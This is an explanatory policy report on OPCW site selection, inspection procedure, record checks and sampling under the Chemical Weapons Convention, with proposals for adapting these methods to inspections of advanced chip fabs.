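The Secretariat selects sites well before inspectors visit them. Staff check the declarations, run simulations and freeze the data, and then the Director-General runs the program that makes the official draw. The Secretariat drew the sites for 2022 from the information it held on 5 November 2021. The latest full-year declarations then covered 2020, so a team arriving in December 2022 could be visiting a site chosen from two-year-old data. Declaration errors also still lead to a few wasted trips. In 2024, three OCPF inspections took place at sites that turned out not to be inspectable.

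### The limit on visits to one country

Part IX limits each plant site to two inspections a year. It also caps a country's combined Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections at three plus 5 percent of the Schedule 3 and OCPF sites it declares, or 20, whichever is lower.

A country with 40 such sites can thus receive up to five visits a year, or one for every eight sites. The ceiling of 20 visits applies from 340 sites upwards, so a country with 1,000 sites can receive only one for every 50. The cap presumably protects countries with large chemical industries from constant inspections, but it also makes a plant's chance of a visit lowest in the countries with the most plants.

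India appears to be close to the limit in most years. It had 18 to 20 Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections combined in each of seven of the eight years from 2012 to 2019, according to figures from its National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention.

When the draw picks more sites in a country than the cap allows, the Secretariat moves the excess visits to other countries. In the plan for 2022, Asian countries had 59 percent of the inspectable OCPF sites but 51 percent of the inspections, while Eastern Europe had 4 percent of the sites and 8 percent of the inspections. Both the moved visits and the square roots contribute to this difference.

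The cap will probably become a bigger problem. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) found that three-quarters of the countries with inspectable sites had few or no OCPFs left that inspectors had never visited. Another 15 countries would reach that point within a few years, leaving four or five with large numbers. The largest of these had up to about 350 uninspected sites in each of pools A, B and C, or roughly 1,000 in all. At the cap of 20 visits a year, inspectors would need about 50 years to see each site once, even with no repeat visits or Schedule 3 inspections there. Five countries at the cap could take 100 inspections a year in total, fewer than the 137 OCPF inspections the OPCW carried out in 2024. The rest would have to be repeat visits in other countries, although the Executive Council's guidelines give priority to sites that have never been inspected.

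### How well the draw finds the relevant sites

The method worked well at first. The OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2013) found that 50 percent of OCPF inspections in 2012 were at high-scoring sites, close to the 54 percent that simulations had predicted. Under the previous method the share was about a third, but the two figures are not strictly comparable because the older score used different values for the product groups.

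Later results were weaker. The table below combines the 2023 report with the OPCW's 2021 and 2022 reports, both titled *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology*. The figures cover all planned inspections, including the many that the OPCW could not carry out because of the pandemic. High-scoring sites made up 22 percent of inspectable sites in all three years.

| Plan for | OCPF inspections at high-scoring sites | Repeat visits | Countries due at least one Article VI inspection |
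|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 33% | 34 of 169 | 61% |
| 2021 | 37% | 27 of 162 | 56% |
| 2022 | 40% | 16 of 162 | 53% |

The last column covers countries with at least one inspectable site of any class. Under guidelines the Council adopted in 2011, inspectors should visit at least 50 percent of these countries each year, and preferably 60 percent. No such country should go more than about eight years between inspections.

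Over these three years, inspections shifted towards high-scoring sites and reached fewer countries. Three years are too few to prove a trade-off, but a simple mechanism would produce one. Most countries have run out of uninspected sites, so they receive inspectors mainly through repeat visits. When the Secretariat schedules fewer repeats, it can make more visits to pool A, which has the high-scoring sites, and these visits go to the few countries that still have many uninspected sites.

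In the plan for 2022, high-scoring sites received nearly twice their proportional share of inspections. Most of this increase seems to come from the division into pools. The typical site scored 55 in pool A, 9 in pool B and 1 in pool C, so choosing most sites from pool A raises the average score of inspected sites. Within pool A, the score made little difference. High-scoring sites were 37 percent of the pool and received 42 percent of its inspections. Low-scoring sites were overrepresented even more, with 14 percent of the pool and 25 percent of its inspections.

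This last result follows from how the Secretariat builds the pools, not from a failure of the formula. Pool A holds the top third of each country's uninspected sites, so it includes some sites even from a country where every site has a low score. Such countries often have few sites, and the geographical points then raise each site's odds of selection.

The OPCW noticed the problem, and its 2021 report recommended that the Secretariat optimise the probability calculation to target the most relevant sites within each pool. The next two reports repeat the finding but drop the recommendation. They are also unclear about the overall result, since their findings describe relatively more low-scoring sites in the selection and their conclusions describe relatively fewer. These could both be true against different baselines, because 40 percent for high-scoring sites is lower than the 50 percent of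 2012 but much higher than 22 percent. The performance of OCPF selection was on the agenda again at intergovernmental consultations in 2024.

A better formula would not be hard to write. The Secretariat could drop the square root from the technical points, or give the technical share more weight than the geographical one. Either change would shift visits from countries that now help to meet the Council's target for coverage to countries with many high-scoring plants. Some of those countries with many high-scoring plants are already at the cap.

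### Applying the rules to fabs

The OCPF method was designed for thousands of sites spread over 80 countries. Advanced fabs occupy about a dozen sites in a handful of places, so both the geographical points and the cap would work badly for them.

Taiwan has four main sites, the United States three, South Korea two, and Ireland and China one each. If all of them had a score of 100 and the inspectorate put them in one pool, the OPCW formula would make Intel's Irish fab about two and a half times more likely to be selected than any one of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan. Nothing about the Irish fab itself would justify this difference, which would arise only because Ireland has no other main site.

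The annual cap on each country's inspections would be worse, because Taiwan, the world's largest producer of AI chips, would get the fewest inspections per site. The cap is three plus 5 percent of a country's sites, or 3.2 for Taiwan's four. Taiwan could therefore receive three inspections a year, which would leave at least one site unvisited, while Ireland could receive two at its only fab.

Even the limit of two visits a year to any one site is too low for a fab. Inspectors can only encounter wafers that the fab started in the three months or so before they arrive, so two visits would miss about half of the year's wafers. An undeclared run could fit between the visits, although records and stocks of finished chips might still reveal it.

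The OPCW's targets for geographical coverage would have little effect, since visits to three of the five hosts would meet the 60 percent goal. Hosts would still care about fairness, and could ask for equal treatment of each fab or for inspection effort in proportion to the number of wafers each fab starts. Neither rule would steer inspectors away from the main producers.

### Visiting every fab

Schedule 2 is a much better model. An inspectorate could visit every advanced fab when the agreement takes effect, record its layout, machines and normal output, and then decide how often to return based on the risk.

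There are good reasons to inspect every site. A single fab could supply a large data centre with an undeclared run of 1,700 wafers, so leaving out even one site would be a serious gap. Companies would probably also accept inspections more readily if their competitors were inspected just as often. The inspectorate would avoid many of the arguments about scores and weights that have kept the OPCW's method interim for so long.

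Four evenly spaced visits a year would be enough for every wafer to be in the fab during one of them. A dozen sites would need 48 visits a year. But staff could predict the dates and move undeclared wafers to another building for a few days, or halt the run and relabel the pods. Inspectors may miss undeclared wafers even if they visit at the right time, and staff who know the date can make finding them much less likely.

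### Keeping some visits random

Random timing would solve part of this problem, but it would require more visits. Suppose the inspectorate divided the year into six-week periods and visited each fab once per period, on a random day that staff did not know in advance. Consecutive visits would be at most 12 weeks apart, which is just under three months, so every wafer processed in the normal time would be in the fab for at least one visit. Each fab would need eight or nine visits a year, for a total of about 100, roughly twice as many as under the even schedule. Fabs can rush a few urgent lots through in less time, so the inspectorate might want even shorter periods.

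Inspectors could also choose at random which lots, machines and records to check inside the fab. A small undeclared run would then be harder to conceal, because the company wouldn't know which bay inspectors would visit and would have to keep every lot consistent with its paperwork.

Weighted random selection of whole sites makes more sense for the plants thatAren't advanced fabs. Hundreds of factories make chips on older processes, and others make photomasks or package finished chips. An agreement might require some of these to file declarations because they could contribute to an undeclared production run. Inspectors could not visit all of them every few weeks, so the inspectorate would have to choose among them, as the OPCW does with a larger number of sites. It could borrow the idea of pools, but it should rank all sites together instead of taking the top third from each country.

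A score for choosing which fabs to inspect would need different factors from the A15 score. Process generation, the number of wafers started, the number of different designs in production and the time since the last visit would be sensible inputs. Size should also count differently than it does in the A15 score. The fab score should keep rising with size, because a large fab can switch products as easily as a small one and has more room to hide a run. A run of 1,700 wafers is 0.7 percent of a year's output at a site that starts 20,000 wafers a month, but 0.14 percent at one that starts 100,000.

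If an inspectorate began with standard electronic declarations, it could also consider how unusual a site's figures look, which the A15 score does not measure. A fab's odds of an extra visit could go up in the same month that its scrap rate rose or it bought more silicon than its declared output required. The OPCW draws its sites once a year, but a fab inspectorate would have to do so much more often because an undeclared production run could start and finish between annual draws.

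Fab inspectors could also let governments propose sites to inspect, which the OPCW has never worked into its formula. A government's intelligence about a fab might be too weak or too secret to support a challenge inspection. If the government could nominate a few sites a year for extra weight in the draw, it could act on that intelligence without making an accusation. Governments might abuse this to burden their own companies' competitors, so each would need a small quota. The inspectorate should keep the nominations secret, so that a fab could not tell whether it was inspected because of a rival government's nomination or by chance.

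## Carrying out an inspection

The Technical Secretariat keeps its inspection schedule confidential, so a company learns that inspectors are coming only after its government receives notice. Parts VII, VIII and IX of the Verification Annex, in the OPCW's text of the treaty, set the terms of the visit:

| | Schedule 2 | Schedule 3 | OCPF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice before the team reaches the site | 48 hours | 120 hours | 120 hours |
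| Longest visit, unless both sides agree to extend it | 96 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Aim: activity matches the declaration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aim: no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aim: no diversion of declared chemicals to weapons | Yes | No | No |
| Access to records | Host must provide it | Only if both sides agree | Only if both sides agree |

Schedule 2 sites are riskier than Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, so they get less warning and longer visits. National guides mostly repeat these terms correctly. One exception is a table in NACWC's *Chemical Industry Inspections*, a training manual for Indian escort officers. The table wrongly lists non-diversion as an aim of inspections at Schedule 3 and OCPF sites, and it gives the limit for Schedule 2 visits as 48 hours, while the manual's main text correctly gives 96.

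Parts VII to IX do not set a team size. According to the UK government's guide for firms, *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, a team usually has two to four inspectors, or up to six if it will take samples. In the Indian manual's example notice, a team of four visits an OCPF with about 150 kilograms of equipment. The team consists of a leader, an analytical chemist and two specialists in chemical production.

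The time limits don't cover the opening briefing or the writing of the findings. Inspectors could insist on working around the clock, but the British guide says they try to keep to the plant's normal hours. If the time limit keeps running overnight, a 24-hour inspection gives them little more than one working day in the plant.

### Before the team arrives

The notice names the site, the inspectors and their time of arrival, and the government has one hour to acknowledge it. A government may reject any inspector without giving a reason when the OPCW first proposes that person. After receiving notice of an inspection, it can no longer remove anyone from the team.

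National Authorities use the notice period to help the company prepare. British officials telephone the site at once. Indian officials send escorts a day or two ahead to help write the briefing, according to NACWC's *Verification*. This preparation saves the inspectors time because staff have already pulled records from the files. The notice period also gives a company with something to hide two to five days to remove evidence.

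Inspections in the United States require the company's consent or a warrant. Under the US rules, BIS's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, the government aims to send the company written notice within six hours of hearing from the OPCW. The company then has four hours to consent. If it does not, BIS seeks an administrative warrant, a court order for a regulatory inspection. About ten of the 48 hours' notice for a Schedule 2 site can therefore pass before BIS applies to a court.

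An American company that consents to an inspection agrees to open any area or record the inspectors need, except for technology under military export controls. But the American official who leads the escorts decides whether a request is reasonable. India and the United Kingdom rely on penalties instead. Refusing, delaying or obstructing an inspection is an offence in India, and a British company that keeps poor records or gives too little access risks prosecution.

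### Arrival and briefing

The team lands at an airport that the government has designated in advance. India brings every team in through Delhi, while the United Kingdom can use any of six airports. Officials check the inspectors' passports and compare their equipment with an approved list. The team leader hands over the mandate, a document from the OPCW's Director-General that states the aims of the visit. The general rules for inspections, in Part II of the treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, forbid the team to go beyond its mandate and require the host to help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing.

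Escorts from the National Authority stay with the inspectors throughout. A British escort team usually has two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down. The escorts pass on the inspectors' requests for clarification. They may watch everything the inspectors do but must not delay the work.

At the site, company staff give a pre-inspection briefing, which may last at most three hours. The British guide says one hour is usually enough. Staff explain the layout, the products, the hazards and the basis of the declaration, and they point out any errors they have found in it. The OPCW's *OCPF PIB Guidelines* also ask for a list of every scheduled chemical on the site, even in amounts too small to declare, and for the names of any other companies inside the same fence.

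Inspectors depend heavily on this briefing, in which the company they are inspecting gives them their first account of the plant. According to the British guide, they arrive knowing little, if anything, about the site's manufacturing processes, because governments do not declare them.

A tour usually follows, which American officials call a windshield tour. BIS recommends that it cover the undeclared plants and shared buildings as well as the declared plants, and advises companies to plan a route that avoids sensitive areas. The inspectors then agree on a work plan with their hosts. In India, the team splits into two groups, and one walks through the plant while the other reads the records.

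### Judging what the equipment could make

In a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 plant, inspectors can follow a chemical from delivery to disposal. The Annex lists the places they may look: storage areas, feed lines, the outside of reaction vessels, control equipment, waste treatment, and the place where staff handle batches that fail quality checks. Inspectors may not operate any equipment, but they can ask staff to carry out an operation while they watch. Staff or escorts take photographs for them.

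Inspectors can interview any employee, with a government representative in the room. The representative may object that a question is irrelevant. If the team leader disagrees, the team submits the question to the government in writing and can note any refusal to answer in its report.

To check for Schedule 1 chemicals, inspectors have to judge whether the equipment could make them. They look at how many corrosion-resistant reactors the plant has, how large they are, what temperatures and pressures they can handle, and whether the plant makes one product or many. They also assess how well the plant protects people from poisonous vapour. BIS lists other possible indicators, including armed guards, blast protection, decontamination equipment and a medical centre ready to treat exposure to Schedule 1 chemicals.

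No single feature shows that a plant is making chemical weapons. A pesticide maker may need corrosion-resistant reactors and vapour detectors for its lawful products, and BIS notes that American plants have many of the listed features because they are routine or compulsory. An inspector who sees several of them together will ask what each is for and compare the answers with what the plant makes. A plant with open, mild-steel tanks and no vapour filters is poorly suited to making nerve agents, so inspectors can rule it out quickly. At a well-equipped multipurpose plant, inspectors can work out from the equipment what the plant could make, but they need records or samples to find out what it has made.

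### What inspectors may not see at an OCPF

Inspectors have the weakest rights at OCPFs. They concentrate on the plants that make unscheduled organic chemicals, especially PSF plants, and the host may use managed access even there. They may ask to see another part of the site only to clear up an ambiguity, and they and the host must agree on the extent of that access. Part II gives inspectors a general right to any record they consider relevant, but the specific rules for each type of site take precedence, and at an OCPF these allow the host to refuse to show records.

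OCPF inspections vary by country. The Indian manual describes them as usually a kind of site tour. According to the British guide, inspectors can be expected to go through production records and other paperwork. The US rules require every inspected facility to show the documents behind its declaration and all records of declared chemicals and their raw materials moving into, around and out of the site, so inspectors at an American OCPF can see more than the treaty guarantees.

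### Reading the records

The OPCW publishes lists of the records its inspectors usually request. The table combines the OCPF list with the one in the OPCW's *Schedule 2 PIB Guidelines* and adds stock and shipping records, which the British guide mentions.

| Record | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|
| Business registration, permits, certificates | The site's name, owner and address are correct |
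| Annual and monthly summaries | Declared totals match the company's own totals |
| Batch logs | The totals come from actual batches |
| Production-system entries, viewed on screen | Paper and electronic records agree |
| Stock counts | Opening and closing amounts are right |
| Purchase, sales and shipping papers | The chemical came from and went where the company says |
| Waste and emissions analyses | Nobody has diverted a chemical and reported it as waste; no undeclared scheduled chemicals are present |
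| List of all chemicals on the site | No Schedule 1 chemicals or undeclared scheduled chemicals are present |

Inspectors start with the declared annual figure and trace it through monthly summaries to individual batches they choose. They cover the past three calendar years and the current year to date at Schedule 2 sites, but only the past year and the current one at Schedule 3 and OCPF sites. Records can have gaps when a plant changes owners, so the US rules require the previous owner to supply any records it kept.

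At a Schedule 3 site, the UK government expects inspectors to account for all of the chemical, as they do at a Schedule 2 site, while the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that spot checks of production logs and similar records should be enough. Spot checks can confirm a declared range of 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, but a few hundred extra tonnes would usually leave the total within that range.

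### A worked material balance

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors add the amount of the chemical that was already there to the amount that came in, subtract what left, and compare the result with what remains. BIS publishes formulas for this, but the one for consumption has the amount consumed on both sides of the equation, presumably by mistake.

Suppose a site began the year with 12 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical in stock. By the day of the visit it has made 85 tonnes, consumed 78 tonnes in making other products, shipped 9 tonnes and disposed of 1 tonne as waste. The stock should be:

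12 + 85 − 78 − 9 − 1 = 9 tonnes

Staff measure the tanks while the inspectors watch, and find 8.6 tonnes. The missing 0.4 tonnes is about 0.4 percent of the 97 tonnes the site has handled. But if the chemical were thiodiglycol, 0.4 tonnes would be enough to make roughly half a tonne of sulfur mustard, so inspectors cannot ignore the discrepancy.

They would probably check the arithmetic and the dates first, since a shipment that left yesterday may not be in the sales ledger yet. Then they would check the instruments. If the flow meter on the production line reads half a percent too high, the true output is about 84.6 tonnes and the gap disappears. The company can support this explanation with calibration records or by testing the meter in front of the inspectors.

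Residues are another common cause. If workers moved the 78 tonnes in 200-kilogram drums and left one kilogram in each, the residue in the 390 drums would account for 0.39 tonnes. The waste figure may also be an estimate. BIS also mentions reblended batches and calculation errors, and the OPCW's guidelines mention destruction of the chemical. Inspectors can test each explanation by following a few batches from the reactor to the customer.

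Inspectors can also look at earlier years. Random errors should sometimes produce a surplus, so a shortfall of the same size every year suggests either a faulty meter or a steady loss that needs explaining. If the gap remains unexplained, the team records it in its findings, and the Secretariat and the government take it up afterwards.

A more serious weakness of a material balance is that it tests only the transactions in the company's books. If the site made another 5 tonnes and shipped them without recording either step, the sum would still come to 9. To detect this, inspectors would have to notice that the site had bought too much raw material for its declared output. An extra 5 tonnes might stand out, since it is 6 percent of declared production, but an extra 0.4 tonnes would probably fall within the normal variation in batch yields.

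### Signing the findings

The team has 24 hours after the inspection to present its preliminary findings and discuss them with its hosts. The OPCW's form for OCPF visits lists declared and verified data side by side. Company staff and escorts read a draft and can suggest corrections. The team leader then signs it, and the government's representative countersigns to acknowledge the contents without necessarily agreeing with them. According to BIS's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, the inspectors do not give a pass or fail grade.

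Most errors are minor. The UK government says that inspectors commonly correct a site's name, owner, address, number of plants, product codes or production range, particularly at OCPFs and on first visits. Some of these corrections still matter, because they can change the site's A15 score and therefore its chance of another visit.

Before inspectors leave a British site, officials check that the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are not taking documents without permission. The inspectors must complete a final report within 10 days. The government can add comments, and the report reaches the Director-General within 30 days of the inspection.

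### Touring a fab

Much of this procedure would work at a fab with little change, because escorts, a briefing, a tour and signed findings do not depend on what the factory makes. The general rules already require inspectors to follow a site's precautions for "controlled environments", which would cover a fab's cleanroom, where filtered air protects the wafers from dust. Inspectors would wear full-body suits and leave most of their equipment outside. They would need more than the 24 hours that the Convention allows at an OCPF, so the 96 hours it allows for Schedule 2 would be a better starting point.

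The equipment check would be much less useful at a fab than at a chemical plant. An inspector can rule out nerve agents at a plant with open steel tanks, but every advanced fab could make AI chips. The check would help mainly at older fabs, where inspectors could confirm that the company had not installed more advanced lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto the wafer.

A tour could also give inspectors a rough estimate of capacity. If the lithography machines were busy nearly all the time but the declared output needed only 80 percent of their capacity, inspectors would have good reason to ask what the rest was used for. But an undeclared run of 1,700 wafers would be far too small to show up in this estimate.

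Inspectors can learn more by looking at the wafers themselves. A sealed pod hides the wafers, but once staff open it, inspectors can often see the grid of chips on a partly finished wafer. If the records describe a lot as phone processors, which fit several hundred to a wafer, and the wafer has only sixty large rectangles, the inspector can see without further analysis that something is wrong. Telling an AI chip from another large chip, such as a server processor, would be harder.

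### The fab's records

Fabs keep more detailed records than most chemical plants, because software has to route every lot through about a thousand steps.

| Chemical plant | Fab | What the fab's record could show |
|---|---|---|
| Batch log | Lot history in the production software | Which machines, recipes and masks each lot used |
| Raw-material purchases | Purchases of blank wafers | The most wafers the fab could have started |
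| Stock count | Count of wafers in production | Whether the factory floor matches the software |
| Equipment log | Each lithography machine's own log | How many wafers the machine processed |
| Shipping papers | Deliveries to packaging companies | How many finished wafers left |
| Waste records | Scrap records | How many wafers failed, and when staff destroyed them |
| List of chemicals on site | Inventory of masks | Which designs the fab could print |

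A hundred lots would have about 100,000 history entries, too many to read on paper. Inspectors would need to search the production software directly and compare its records with ones it does not control, such as the logs on the lithography machines. A wafer that passes through lithography 50 times leaves 50 entries in those logs, so 1,700 hidden wafers would leave 85,000. Staff who deleted the lots from the production software would also have to alter every machine's log. The total number of entries would be weaker evidence, since fabs also add entries when they repeat steps that went wrong.

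### Counting wafers

The material balance would be more exact at a fab than at a chemical plant, because staff can count individual wafers. Residue in drums or flow meter error can explain a missing quantity of a chemical, but not a missing wafer.

Suppose a fab began the quarter with 60,000 wafers in production and started another 60,000. It shipped 57,000 and scrapped 1,500, so 61,500 should remain. If the fab is also making 1,700 unrecorded wafers, the factory floor will hold 63,200. An undeclared run still in production therefore appears as a surplus, whereas diverted chemicals appear as a shortage. The same surplus appears if the company records the wafers as scrap and keeps processing them. If it records them as another customer's product, the count will match the records, and inspectors will have to find the mismatch in the masks or on the wafers.

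Test wafers complicate the count. Fabs run large numbers of them to check their machines, and often clean and reuse them. A company could buy blank wafers as test wafers and then use them in an undeclared run, so the balance has to include test wafers.

At 25 wafers to a pod, the 63,200 wafers would fill about 2,530 pods, of which 68 would belong to the undeclared run. Inspectors could not easily count all the pods while machines and overhead vehicles were moving them, but they could check a random sample. They would read each sampled pod's tag and the ID codes on its wafers, and compare both with the software's records. Checking 50 pods would give about a 75 percent chance of picking at least one of the 68, and checking 100 would give about 94 percent. If each check took ten minutes, two inspectors working separately could check 100 pods in a little over eight hours.

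Inspectors would have to sample positions in the building, such as storage slots and machine loading points, instead of lots from the fab software's list, because undeclared lots would not be on that list.

A company could spread the run over a year, with about 17 undeclared pods in the fab at any time. The chance that a sample of 100 would include one would then drop to about 50 percent. Eight such visits in a year would still give a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one, if the pods were in the building and the inspectors recognised the mismatch.

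### What a company could do with several days' notice

An OCPF receives 120 hours' notice of an inspection. In that time, a chemical plant may be able to finish a batch, ship it and clean the reactor, but a lot of wafers would get only about a twentieth of the way through production. A company with an undeclared run in its fab would therefore have to move, destroy or disguise the wafers.

Moving the wafers would take little effort. A full pod weighs less than 10 kilograms, so one van could carry all 68. Some production steps have to follow one another within hours, so a badly timed pause would ruin wafers, but staff could pause at a safer point. They could return the pods after the inspectors left and lose only about a week.

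The Convention's rules for challenge inspections address this problem. Within 12 hours of the inspectors' landing, the host must start recording the vehicles that leave the site, and the inspectors may check departing vehicles under managed access. They may not search people or private cars, even though a car could carry several pods. Article VI inspections have no equivalent rules. A fab agreement could require the host to start recording everything that leaves the site as soon as it receives notice, and to have staff open any container large enough to hold a pod.

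Five days would also be long enough to alter records, especially for a company that had prepared the changes in advance. The inspectorate could guard against this by having each fab send it a digital fingerprint of its production records every night. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file. It does not reveal the contents, but changing a single entry produces a different code. If staff rewrote last month's lot histories after receiving notice, the new files would not match the old codes. The codes would not expose entries that were false from the start, so inspectors would still have to compare the records with the wafers.

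Inspectors could give much less notice at a fab than at a chemical plant, because fabs run day and night, their records are electronic, and an inspectorate that visited every few weeks would already know the layout. A few hours would be enough to bring escorts to the site if the National Authority kept some nearby. American fabs would need separate arrangements, because a company could take four hours to consent and then make the government go to court, which could easily turn a few hours' notice into a day or more. The agreement could deal with this by making consent to all future visits a condition of the fab's operating licence.

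## Taking samples to find undeclared products

A company can rewrite a batch log more easily than it can change what is in its pipes. The OPCW's *Report on Schedule 2 Sampling and Analysis Start-Up Period* (2008) calls sampling the only tool that can screen for undeclared scheduled chemicals, because an inspector can't tell what is in a vessel by looking at it.

Under the treaty, inspectors "shall" take samples at Schedule 2 sites and "may" do so at Schedule 3 sites and OCPFs. The purpose in both cases is to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, not to find out what else is in a company's products.

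### Drawing and dividing a sample

Plant staff normally draw the sample while the inspectors and government escorts watch. Under the U.S. Code, the owner or operator of an American site decides who draws it. Staff know the valves and the hazards, but they could draw the sample from the wrong place, so inspectors need to understand the pipework well enough to notice.

A sample can come from a reactor, a storage tank, a waste stream, the soil or a wiped surface. Some sites have a facility agreement, a standing document that sets the rules for inspections there and may name the sampling points. Naming them in advance avoids arguments during the inspection but also lets the company know where inspectors will look. During the OPCW's first sampling inspections, teams stayed inside the declared plant. The OPCW later told governments that it might also sample elsewhere on the declared site if a team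 had good reason.

Inspectors need only small samples, usually 5 millilitres of an organic liquid, 250 millilitres of water or 250 grams of soil, according to the OPCW's laboratory. The team divides each sample into eight portions. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), two are for analysis at the site and four are in reserve for outside laboratories. The host government keeps one and holds the last jointly with the inspectors. A government that disputes a result can test its own portion, and the jointly held portion protects each side against tampering by the other. The inspectors also keep a written record of who has held each portion and seal their instrument when they leave it unattended in a shared laboratory.

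### Identifying a chemical

The inspectors' main instrument combines gas chromatography, which separates the chemicals in a mixture, with mass spectrometry, which identifies them.

A chemist prepares the sample in a solvent and injects a tiny amount into a long, thin, heated tube. Helium carries the vapour through it. Some chemicals cling to the tube's lining more than others, so they come out at different times. As each one emerges, a beam of electrons breaks its molecules into charged fragments, and the instrument measures their masses. A sarin molecule has a mass of 140 units, for example, but its strongest signals are at 99 and 125. The time in the tube and the pattern of fragments together identify a chemical much more reliably than either does alone.

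Many nerve agent breakdown products do not vaporise easily, so the chemist first adds a reagent that makes them more volatile. The team also runs a standard mixture to check the instrument and a blank solvent to check for contamination, because a trace left over from an earlier inspection could otherwise be mistaken for a chemical from the current site.

The Bureau of Industry and Security put the portable instrument's detection limit at 1 to 10 parts per million. With a limit of 5 parts per million, it could detect 50 grams of a scheduled chemical in a ten-tonne tank. The OPCW's slide set *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* compares one part per billion to a single sheet of a toilet roll stretching from New York to London. At that concentration, a simple instrument of this kind cannot survey a sample for unknown chemicals, so the chemist has to decide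 in advance which one to look for.

The on-site test also shows whether a chemical is present but not how much, so a harmless impurity and a deliberate batch can give the same result. On several of the first sampling inspections, the instrument detected traces of chemicals in the OPCW's database, and the teams concluded from the plant's known chemistry that these were expected impurities. In 2008 the OPCW's laboratory was developing a way to estimate amounts, which would make such cases easier to settle.

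### The database and the blinded mode

The inspectors' software compares each chemical in the sample with the OPCW Central Analytical Database. By about 2014 the database held data on some 5,000 scheduled chemicals. The Schedules have far fewer entries than that, but some entries cover families of related chemicals. The OPCW's laboratory and its partner laboratories supply the data, outside experts check it, and the Executive Council approves it. The experts held their 62nd meeting in September 2026, according to the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents*.

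A company may worry that the same analysis will reveal its solvents, catalysts or an unreleased product. It can ask the team to use "blinded" mode, in which the software analyses the whole sample but displays only the matches with the database. If a tank holds a new drug and a trace of thiodiglycol, inspectors see only the thiodiglycol. In "open" mode they see the full results, and if the host agrees they can also load commercial libraries that cover ordinary chemicals.

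The software counts a chemical as identified if its match score is above 80 percent. The score measures how similar two patterns are, not the probability that the identification is right. A lower cutoff would produce more false alarms, and a higher one would miss more chemicals in dirty samples.

The OPCW's laboratory calls process impurities and false positives the biggest challenge in sampling. If inspectors took three samples on each of 200 inspections a year, and the test wrongly identified a scheduled chemical in one sample out of 100, they would have six false alarms a year. That is probably far more than the number of real violations, and each false alarm could look like evidence that a government was making chemical weapons. Inspectors therefore need a second analysis and an account of the plant's chemistry before they can rely on a match.

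The blinded mode makes false alarms harder to resolve, because it hides the other chemicals that might explain a match. It can also miss chemicals that are not in its database. On one early inspection, the database had no data on three of the four Schedule 2 chemicals that the site had declared, so a blinded instrument would have displayed nothing for those three. Novel agents are harder to detect, because a database of scheduled chemicals has no entry for a poison that governments have not yet listed. In 2013 the OPCW's Director-General noted that the Secretariat also needed data on relevant unscheduled chemicals.

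Most governments have accepted the open mode. Inspectors used it in 11 of the first 13 sampling inspections and used the blinded mode in the other 2, so host governments apparently thought the escorts and confidentiality rules protected companies well enough.

### How often inspectors take samples

The OPCW took nine years to start routine sampling. Science & Technology Review (2003), a magazine from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported in May that inspectors had not officially collected a sample from any site. By mid-2006 they had sampled a few Schedule 2 sites, each time at the host government's request.

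In a trial that then ran from September 2006 to March 2008, inspectors took samples at 13 Schedule 2 sites in 13 countries, including China, India, Japan and the United States. The OPCW chose only sites that inspectors had visited before and that had batch or multipurpose equipment, which could most easily make something undeclared. The teams found no undeclared scheduled chemicals. Each inspection needed two extra chemists, which typically raised the team from three people to five, and cost about €15,000 more than one without sampling.

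After the trial, the OPCW planned 8 to 10 sampling inspections for 2008, up to 12 for 2009 and a gradual increase after that, but the increase did not last. OPCW (2025) counted 11 in 2015, 6 in 2019, a total of 2 from 2020 to 2023, and 6 in 2024. The pandemic explains some of the decline, but the number had already fallen by almost half before it began. Even if all six inspections in 2024 were at Schedule 2 sites, where inspectors "shall" sample under the treaty, they covered only one in seven of that year's Schedule 2 inspections. At that rate, inspectors would sample an inspectable Schedule 2 site about once every 38 years.

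Companies also get time to prepare. The equipment has to clear customs, so the trial inspections came with five days' notice instead of the treaty's minimum of 48 hours. Spiez Laboratory's *Training on CWC Obligations for Industry* tells Swiss companies to expect at least ten days. Even if staff clean the reactors in that time, residues may remain in seals, waste tanks and the dead ends of pipes.

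The same kind of analysis has recently found signs of chemical warfare agents at undeclared locations in Syria. After the government fell in December 2024, OPCW teams began visiting undeclared locations with possible links to the old chemical weapons programme. Samples from one location, visited in November 2025, contained indicators of nerve agents, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). A sample from another had already tested positive for a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. The teams, which were not conducting Article VI inspections, had interviews with weapons experts and thousands of documents to guide them. A team on a routine Article VI inspection has no such leads and usually takes one to three samples.

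### Whether to sample at OCPFs

The word "may" leaves room for disagreement about how freely inspectors should use sampling at an OCPF. The UK government tells companies that the OPCW does sample at such sites and that countries cannot refuse. In 2006, when no OCPF had yet given a sample, the Bureau of Industry and Security called sampling intrusive and promised to negotiate with the OPCW over its use and suggest alternatives where possible.

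Inspectors have reason to take samples at OCPFs, the large majority of inspectable sites, because hosts there may withhold records. A sample may therefore be the only independent evidence that a plant makes no Schedule 1 chemicals. Many OCPFs also have the flexible equipment that made Schedule 2 sites good candidates for the trial.

One objection to sampling is that it takes time and money. One trial inspection used all of its 96 hours, four times what inspectors normally get at an OCPF. Sampling on all 137 OCPF inspections in 2024 would have cost about €2 million at the trial's prices. Companies can also object that a sample could reveal products they do not have to name in their declarations. These are good reasons not to sample everywhere, but they are weaker against sampling on a few visits a year to multipurpose PSF plants, with the instrument in blinded mode.

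### Sending samples abroad

If the on-site analysis leaves doubt, the OPCW can send the reserved portions to at least two designated laboratories. To qualify, a laboratory must earn three A grades, or two As and a B, on its last three regular tests (OPCW, 2024). At the end of 2024, 30 laboratories in 25 countries were qualified to analyze environmental samples, which include soil and water.

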